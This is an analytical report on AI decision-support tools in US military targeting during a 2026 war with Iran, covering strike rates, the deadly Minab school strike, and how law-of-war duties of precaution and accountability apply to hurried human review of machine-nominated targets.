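| 5,000 a day | US Army | Targets it might identify with future tools |
| 1,000 an hour | 18th Airborne Corps | Tactical decisions, as a goal |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Central Command | Targets struck at the start of the Iran war |
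| More than 13,000 in 38 days | White House | Targets struck in Iran |

Only the Iran figures are counts of attacks. Manson's figures are capacities, and a staff with a capacity of 5,000 might review only 50 targets a day and strike ten. The army's figure of 55 a day is the only one in the table for targets that a staff identified on an actual deployment. It is about a ninetieth of what the army hopes for, though there may not have been many more targets to find on a quiet deployment.

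### A thousand targets on the first day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS credits Maven with helping them do it and calls the number ten times what was possible before. But Manson, who has reported on the system for years, told Hendrix that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Hitting 1,000 targets in a day requires aircraft and missiles, which Maven does not provide. With enough of both and a large target bank, a staff could hit that many using much older software.

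Much depends on how many of those targets the staff had prepared beforehand. There is no firm number, but indirect evidence suggests a large share. RUSI mentions decades of accumulated data, and the timing also fits. If nearly 900 strikes came in the first 12 hours, and the day's total was not far above 1,000 targets, the pace fell steeply in the second half of the day. One would expect that drop from a force working through a prepared plan, although strikes and targets are not quite the same unit.

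The types of target also suggest advance preparation. By the White House's count of 8 April, the 13,000 included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. Factories and many headquarters and radar sites don't move, so reviewers could have opened, debated and approved their target folders weeks or years before the war.

The first day is therefore weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each target, and the later weeks may be more informative. After striking 1,000 targets on the first day, US forces struck about 12,000 over the next 37 days, or some 324 a day. A prepared target bank shrinks as a war goes on, as Israel's did in Gaza. The American bank for Iran was probably far larger, but more of the later targets must have come from intelligence gathered during the fighting, unless many of the later strikes hit old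 targets again. Reviewers could therefore have had more unfamiliar target folders, and more work, in a slower week in March than on the first day.

How much time that allowed for each target depends on the number of reviewers. Twenty people working six effective hours a day would have had about 22 minutes of combined working time for all the checks on each of 324 targets. Two hundred people would have had nearly four hours. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven had over 50,000 users, with hundreds sharing the same information at once. Many of these users would have had nothing to do with approving strikes. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that attention to targeting has hidden the military's other uses of AI, such as planning, coordination and logistics.

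Stanley's official statement credits Maven and a related data platform with enabling the strikes on more than 13,000 targets and with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also says that the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. The two claims must measure different things. Synchronising includes getting several staffs and units to agree on a plan in meetings, while a search through stored video could plausibly take seconds. If "seconds" covered everything from identification to approval, no reviewer could have had time to read a target folder.

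Stanley writes that in Iraq and Afghanistan, "scaling operations meant scaling people". He presents the end of that link as progress, and it surely was for the analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. But when a force had to add analysts to add targets, it also added people who might notice a mistake. His statement includes no error rates or review times.

There was a military reason to hurry, because Iran was shooting back. Stanley mentions missile and drone attacks on commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in the early days of the war. The Arms Control Association, which is mostly critical of AI targeting, reports officials' argument that choosing new targets quickly kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. That reason applies much less to industrial targets, and the White House's list had almost as many of those as air defences.

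### "Humans will always make final decisions"

On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the war, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). He added that AI tools could cut processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. In April, according to Good Morning America, President Trump also told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions.

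Cooper's two claims can both be true, since software can do in seconds what used to take a day and a person can then decide. He did not say how long the person takes, or whether reviewers look at the original evidence or only at the software's summary. In his video briefing the same day, he stressed making decisions faster than the enemy can react, which implies that the human part should be quick too.

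Retired American commanders have defended this arrangement. David Deptula, who planned much of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports the steps leading to a strike or controls them. Joseph Votel, another retired general, favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Deptula's distinction helps to tell Maven from an autonomous weapon, but it is less useful for judging how carefully officers review recommendations, because an officer who accepts every one within five seconds still has formal control.

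Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, has warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if people rely on the machine's output. The Arms Control Association quotes this as a concern about how targeting could develop. No American reviewer in the Iran war has yet given a public account as detailed as that of the Israeli officer who described a 20-second check, so Amaral's warning is based mainly on what is known about automation bias in general.

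### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a long-established naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

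Accounts of the death toll differ. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reported Iran's count of at least 168 dead, most of them schoolchildren. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* gives 175. In July, Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reported at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 people wounded. The lowest figure comes with a breakdown and is the safer minimum, but it does not show that the higher ones are wrong.

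By any of these counts, it was the deadliest single incident of the war for civilians. Vision of Humanity cites a monitoring group's total of more than 1,700 civilian deaths, so roughly a tenth of them occurred at this one building. A force could have a very low error rate across 13,000 targets and still do this much harm with one mistake.

Investigations by the BBC, NPR, CBC and the New York Times concluded that US forces had most likely carried out the strike. The New York Times also reported that a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. According to the Arms Control Association, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that US intelligence maps failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a civilian school. If that is right, the missile hit the building the planners had chosen, as in Belgrade in 1999, so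 better aim would not have helped.

The mistake does not seem to have been hard to find. The wall is visible in satellite pictures, and East Post, an Indian news site, points out that the school was active on social media and had its own website. Reporters identified the building as a school within days of the strike. Anyone who had compared a recent image with the folder, or searched for the place's name, would have had a reason to stop.

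By mid-July the Pentagon had issued no official statement on the strike, according to Opinio Juris. The findings made public by then were preliminary and had come mostly through unnamed officials.

### Old records, software and haste

Some critics see the Minab school strike as a failure of AI targeting. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) notes that US officials have confirmed that AI processed intelligence and helped analysts identify potential targets in the operation. The strongest claim against the software comes from an Arms Control Association article, which states that the school "had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". But the same article calls AI's role in the strike unclear, and it quotes the New York Times as reporting that officials thought new technology an unlikely cause and blamed "human error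 in wartime". Those officials had an interest in defending a system that the Pentagon was expanding, but the article's one sentence about the target list is not enough to establish that software nominated the school.

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher and strong critic of military language models, told Democracy Now! about an earlier case involving a different kind of error. A model translated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a targeting list. Somebody caught that mistake, but Khlaaf thinks operators under time pressure often won't double-check, partly because it is hard to see why a system reached its conclusion. Khlaaf, too, described AI's part in Minab as unclear.

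East Post argues the opposing view, that people failed and the machine at most repeated their error, because humans created the database entry and neglected to update it for at least a decade. This explanation fits the preliminary findings best. If the records already described the site as military, an image-recognition program did not need to mistake classrooms for barracks, and a staff using paper maps could have made the same error.

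Even if the records were at fault, the software may bear some responsibility too. Maven's main selling point is that it combines many sources on one map. A ten-year-old entry and a picture taken that morning can appear side by side in the same format, and a hurried user may not notice how old the entry is. Software could also have helped prevent the strike, for instance by comparing each folder with recent images and flagging a new wall. Opinio Juris similarly argues that the usual question, whether an AI mistook a school for a military target, is too narrow, and that investigators should examine the whole organisation of people, data and software that produced the decision.

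Some who attribute the strike to human error also put some of the blame on cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. In 2025 the Trump administration moved to close Pentagon offices that its predecessor had set up to reduce civilian harm. Such staff could have pressed for a recheck of old folders before the war. But the wall went up by 2016 and the offices dated from after 2021, so the record was already years out of date when they opened, and nobody corrected it while they were running. The cuts did not cause the mistake, though they may have removed a chance to catch it. Showing that they mattered would require evidence that the lost staff would have examined this particular building.

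Haste is the other possible cause, though the evidence for it is circumstantial. The strike came on the busiest day of the campaign, when reviewers would have had the least time for last-minute checks. But the school was a fixed building beside a known base, and the error was about ten years old, so staff had probably opened the folder well before the war. Twenty reviewers, each working six effective hours a day, could have given 1,000 folders a fresh one-hour check in a little over eight working days. That would have been a modest delay for attackers who chose when the war began.

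The demand for targets may still have played a part earlier. If commanders wanted a very long list for the opening night, planners may have carried over old entries in bulk rather than reopening each one, and the pressure would then have shortened the review in peacetime. To find out, investigators would need records from the target folder showing when someone last looked at an image of the school, who confirmed that it was military, and how long the final check before the strike took. They would also need to know whether the school was on the no-strike list and, if it was, why the check against it failed.

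### The September hearing

Minab kept Congress's attention on the subject. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) discusses several bills from the summer that would add safeguards. Witnesses at the 16 September hearing in Washington, which Oliverio reported, questioned whether human approval was enough.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members that examines human rights, appears to have announced this hearing in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the University of Massachusetts Boston and an institute for innovative governance. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was more useful for hearing the criticism than for testing it against the military's records. The commission also put Yuval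 Abraham's article on Lavender into the record, which shows how much the American debate draws on evidence from Gaza.

Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026) is a Russian summary of the Defense News report on the hearing, which concluded that the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. In Belgrade, the analyst who doubted the target had time and information but no authority to stop the strike. At Minab, the preliminary findings point to bad information. Neither case shows that reviewers would have caught the mistake if they had spent longer on the same target folder.

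If the military does not record how much time the reviewers had or what the software contributed, outsiders may never find out. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the Department of War could not say whether AI had been used in strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. If the department kept no better records in 2026, its own investigators may be unable to determine Maven's role in the strike on the school.

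## What the law of war requires of a hurried review

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to do things that take time, though it sets no minimum time for checking a target. Most of these duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A round table record from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) divides the article into seven duties. Four of them most directly affect review time.

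| Duty | Article 57 | Matching customary rule | Work for the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | 57(1) | Rule 15 | Look for risks to civilians throughout an operation |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | Rule 16 | Confirm what the building is, who uses it and where it stands |
| Choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Rule 17 | Compare weapons, angles and times of day |
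| Cancel or suspend the attack if the facts change | 57(2)(b) | Rule 19 | Look again before the strike |

Under the rule of proportionality, attackers must also refrain from a strike if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify targets covers every decision that can raise or lower the chance of attacking a civilian by mistake, not only the final review. These decisions include deciding which groups of people are lawful targets, choosing the features that the software looks for and setting the score threshold for listing someone as a target. Otherwise, a staff could carefully establish that one factory was a lawful target, then bomb a similar one nearby because of careless identification,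 without breaching the duty. On Wolf's view, the duty applied when Israeli officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold, whatever reviewers did afterwards.

Commanders must do some of the work before any particular target appears. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal wrote that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information on potential targets. A blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) also cites Article 57 as the basis for a commander's duty to obtain information. But it warns that the United States has often taken considerable precautions and then undercut them by defining lawful targets too broadly.

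### States outside the treaty

Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol, but both must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they regard them as legally binding. According to the ICRC's legal casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities are in customary law as well as the Protocol, and the customary versions apply both to wars between states and to wars with armed groups. The rule numbers in the table come from the ICRC's study of customary law. *Principle of precautions*, a page by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, matches them to the Protocol.

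Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is probably customary law. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at West Point, treats it as custom in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He adds that both the United States and Israel accept the Protocol's definition of a military objective. An American or Israeli officer would therefore struggle to argue that the duty doesn't exist, but could still dispute details. For example, the United States long denied that custom requires staff to presume an object is civilian when its status is in doubt. Since July 2023, however, the Pentagon's law of war manual has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

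These duties apply whatever technology a force uses. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 159 to two for a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI (Sari and Evans, 2026, *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*).

### What makes a precaution feasible

A precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Sari and Evans explain that the drafters deliberately left many rules of war open because battles are unpredictable. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, also reject a single threshold for the required certainty, partly because it doesn't reflect how targeting works. This openness lets commanders adapt a check to the target, but it also means that a reviewer who thinks four minutes is too short has no legal minimum to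 cite.

In Wolf's reading, the law requires a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Extra review time is a disadvantage because the same staff will process fewer targets. Wolf imagines a software change that halves the number of wrong nominations but delays the software's use and requires more computing. If 20 of every 100 nominations are wrong, the change removes ten mistakes. If only one in 100 is wrong, it removes one mistake from every 200 nominations, and the military disadvantage may outweigh that benefit.

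This comparison leaves out the number of targets each system nominates. Suppose the less accurate system nominates 100 targets a day and the more accurate one nominates 5,000. Halving the errors would then prevent 10 mistaken nominations a day in the first system and 25 in the second. A one-off improvement to the software could therefore do more good in the more accurate system.

Review time is different because the total grows with the list. If ten more minutes per target would halve the errors, preventing each mistake would take less than two hours of work with the list of 100 and more than 33 hours with the list of 5,000. A force could argue that its software produced so many targets that extra checking was no longer feasible.

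### Does a tempo the attacker chose count?

The central legal dispute about hurried review is whether an attacker may justify a short review by pointing to a strike rate it chose itself. Under a broad reading of "feasible" in Article 57, every circumstance counts, including that strike rate, while under a narrow reading, time pressure counts only if the enemy or events forced it on the attacker. The article's text does not settle which reading is correct.

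Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, supports the narrow reading. It accepts that feasibility depends on operational constraints, but argues that attackers cannot justify skipping precautions by citing a shortage of time they created themselves. Human Rights Watch is campaigning for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, so the briefing partly argues for how states should interpret the law.

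Schmitt is closer to the broad reading. He writes that the tempo of a battle and the time-sensitivity of targets strongly affect the targeting process and help determine whether a staff carried it out reasonably. He does not distinguish a tempo the enemy forced from one the attacker chose. Wolf also counts producing fewer targets as a military disadvantage without asking who set the pace.

When a rocket launcher is about to fire at a town, the enemy has set the deadline, so a check of a minute or two may be enough on either reading. Schmitt gives a rocket launcher as an example of a target that staff can verify very quickly. But if the launcher got only 90 seconds of review because the one lawyer on duty was working through 200 houses, the attacker created that backlog, even though the enemy set the deadline. On the narrow reading, the backlog would not excuse missing something that an available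 lawyer would have caught.

Suppose analysts think a junior fighter sleeps in the same house every night. The house will still be there tomorrow, and the fighter will probably be back. On the narrow reading, another day of checking is feasible unless something other than the attacker's own schedule prevents it. On the broad reading, the commander can reply that reviewers have 400 targets to get through and that time spent on this house delays the rest. The strength of that reply depends on the other targets. If many are launchers, the delay could lead to deaths. If they are 399 more houses that can also wait, the delay mainly makes the force miss its daily target quota, and meeting a quota is not in itself a military advantage.

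The narrow reading is harder to apply when the attacker chose a fast pace for a good military reason. An air force that hits many radars on the opening night protects its pilots, and it would lose surprise if it spread the strikes over a month. It might be more workable to consider what military advantage the force would lose by waiting to strike a particular target, whoever set the pace. That test would justify a hurried review of the radars on the opening night, but not of the house. Even for the radars, an attacker who chooses when the war starts can usually do the long check beforehand.

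A deeper disagreement is whether the legal assessment should include staffing decisions made before the night of the strike. If it doesn't, having only eight reviewers is a fixed limit on how much anyone can check. But Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and people who plan 400 strikes a day can also plan for enough reviewers. The tribunal committee's view that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system supports considering these earlier decisions, although its report was advice to a prosecutor, not a court ruling.

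### The reasonable commander and the brief check

Lawyers judge a targeting decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025), an article in the Red Cross's law journal, cites legal scholars who call this standard "objective but qualified". The standard allows for the commander's experience and the confusion of war, but an honest belief is not enough if no reasonable commander would have shared it. A strike that kills civilians by mistake is therefore not automatically unlawful, but a strike may be unlawful even when it hits a fighter if nobody properly checked the target.

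Whether a commander can meet this standard with a brief check of a machine's output depends largely on which mistakes the check can reveal. Wolf describes two ways for a reviewer to catch errors. One is to look at some of the underlying data and ask whether the result seems plausible, which takes time, training and software that people can understand. The other is to apply a fact that the software has not used, as when the officer checked that each person on Lavender's list was male. This can be quick, but it catches only the mistakes exposed by that fact.

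Wolf also treats measuring the software's error rate as a precaution. A commander who knows the current error rate for a particular kind of target has some basis for deciding how long a check should take.

Schmitt thinks criticism of the 20-second check is "somewhat isolated" from the wider targeting process, in which other people review the target later. He still finds it especially troubling that some analysts reportedly accepted whatever the systems produced. Sari and Evans point out that people who delegate tasks to a machine do not delegate their legal duties. If they can't tell whether an output is sound, they may break the law, either because the output is wrong or because they had a duty to make sure it was sound and did not. They also criticise Britain's Ministry of Defence, whose directive on military AI has a section on ethics and law that devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics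 and three to law. That leaves officials with little guidance on which legal checks they must keep when planners want assurance to "accelerate tempo".

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, doubts that even a longer check would be enough when software generates the target profiles. A civilian who joins the fighting loses protection only while taking part, so a reviewer needs to know what that person is doing now. Villar argues that a profile built from correlations doesn't provide this context, so approving it is not a real legal assessment. The same objection may also rule out relying on a folder written by a human analyst, since that is a selective summary too.

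Villar accepts software that only presents information for people to assess. Schmitt, relying on the Israeli military's account, describes Lavender as that kind of database. The officers who spoke to Abraham, however, said it scored people and marked them as suspected militants. Much of the disagreement between Villar and Schmitt is therefore about what Lavender did, and they might reach similar legal conclusions if they agreed on the facts.

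Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the assumption that decision-support systems are harmless because a person makes the final decision. They analyse the reported Israeli systems and argue that such software increasingly helps identify, select and nominate targets, and can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in those steps. They warn that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort oversight. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, make a similar argument about time pressure, limits on human thinking and opaque software.

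Dorsey and Bo want regulators to address more than autonomous weapons. A ban on those weapons would not apply when a reviewer has 20 seconds to approve a nominated target, because a person still formally decides. Their case study relies on reports that the Israeli military disputes, but the gap in regulation would exist even if those reports were wrong.

### How faster tools could widen the duty

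Schmitt argues that existing law can handle these systems. Software that combines everything the force knows about a target makes an analyst less likely to miss a crucial report and frees time for a more thorough assessment. He thinks failing to use such a system could, in some circumstances, breach the duty to take feasible precautions. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* acknowledges the claim that rapid AI suggestions leave too little room for human judgement, and points to the Israeli military's procedures for approving and planning strikes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American research organisation CNA, stresses that armed forces have a positive duty to take precautions as well as a duty not to attack civilians.

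Under this argument, better tools can make the law more demanding. If an analyst needs an hour to compare a folder with recent satellite images, a commander trying to stop a launcher may reasonably skip the comparison. If software can do it in a minute, skipping it is much harder to defend. The same reasoning might apply to saved time, though Schmitt does not go that far. When software cuts an hour of data gathering from each target, an extra half-hour of review becomes practicable, and a commander who uses the whole hour to process more targets should have to explain why.

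### Casualty cut-off values

A casualty cut-off value is a number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior commander must approve a strike. It saves review time by letting junior commanders decide the other strikes. Suppose a general spends ten minutes on each of 100 proposed strikes, or nearly 17 hours in total. If 90 of them fall below the cut-off, the general needs only 100 minutes for the remaining ten.

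The United States used these values in several campaigns and sometimes set them at zero, so that a strike expected to kill even one civilian needed senior approval. Dorsey says they were introduced in 2011, but also cites a reported threshold of 30 in the Iraq war, which began in 2003, so less formal versions may be older. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018.

The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, whom Dorsey cites, explains that the values were meant to determine when commanders pass a decision upwards, not how many deaths the law allows. A strike below the cut-off can still be unlawful, because one expected death may be excessive if the target is an almost worthless shed. If the military advantage is great enough, a strike above the cut-off can be lawful.

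Dorsey replies that the number still works as an anchor. A commander who sees an estimate of eight and a cut-off of ten may feel that the main question is settled and stop looking for ways to reduce the harm. In Gaza, officers described preset limits that some staff seem to have treated as permission. The effect probably depends on the cut-off, since more strikes go to a senior reviewer when it is zero, and many deadly strikes skip that extra review when it is 20.

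Attackers should first take every feasible precaution, then ask whether the remaining civilian harm would be excessive. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note, Dorsey argues that casualty estimates and cut-offs encourage staff to go straight to whether the number is acceptable. Time pressure makes skipping precautions more tempting, since a precaution such as finding out when a family leaves the house may take days. Dorsey warns that AI could speed up this shift and make the assessments seem more precise than they are. Some estimation models, for instance, leave out secondary explosions but still produce an exact-looking figure.

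*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* is more favourable, arguing that AI is likely to make some vague parts of targeting law more objective. People can also use numbers to spot bad judgement. Dorsey wants armed forces to compare the harm they expected with the harm they caused, which is easier if they recorded an estimate before the strike. Dorsey would also slow down the highest-stakes decisions by requiring a person to stop and assess the evidence at fixed points. Dorsey's account of how numbers affect commanders is plausible and fits the experiments on anchoring, but it is mainly a legal and historical argument. Researchers could test it by giving commanders the same cases with and without a cut-off and recording which precautions they consider.

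### Who answers for the pace?

Suppose a senior commander orders 400 strikes a day, a reviewer gives a nomination 20 seconds, another commander approves it, and the strike kills a family. The state is responsible if the strike broke the law of war, and Schmitt notes that this is true even when members of its armed forces exceed their orders. Establishing who is personally guilty of a crime is much harder. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, ask whether the blame lies with programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders or their superiors, and write that existing legal frameworks are hard to apply to such cases.

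The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. It does not make failing to take a feasible precaution a separate crime. A reviewer who made an honest mistake in 20 seconds would therefore usually not be guilty, and may not even count as someone who "decides" on the attack under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. A reviewer who recognised a house as civilian and approved the strike anyway could be guilty of a war crime.

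The approving commander made the decision and cannot delegate that duty to the software. A court would want to know what the commander had been told. If the target folder described a 20-second check as a full validation, the commander might have been reasonable to rely on it. That would be much harder to argue if the commander knew how short the check was and that one nomination in ten was wrong.

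The person who set the target quota may have had the most influence over the review, but that person's guilt may be the hardest to prove. A quota is not unlawful in itself, and a force with enough staff could review 400 strikes a day carefully. Superiors can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and there may be none if everyone lower down made honest mistakes. Prosecutors would then have to show that the superior committed a crime directly, for example by ordering strikes while knowing that they would hit civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, which might cover a superior who ignored repeated warnings that reviewers couldn't identify their targets.

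The duty to take precautions applies more readily than criminal law to the person who sets a strike quota, because setting the number of strikes and assigning the reviewers can be part of planning an attack. Engineers are further from the decision. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza*, a survey of experts' responses, says the legal debate has largely overlooked their role, and Sari and Evans note that companies have no duty under the law of armed conflict to ensure that their products comply with it.

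*JUSTICE* mentions accountability as one reason to keep people in targeting decisions. A signature identifies a person but does not show whether that person had the time or information to catch a mistake. Investigators would also need the order that set the quota, the number of reviewers on duty and any requests for more time. A reviewer's written warning to superiors that the checks are too short may not stop the next strike, but it makes it harder for them to claim later that they did not know.
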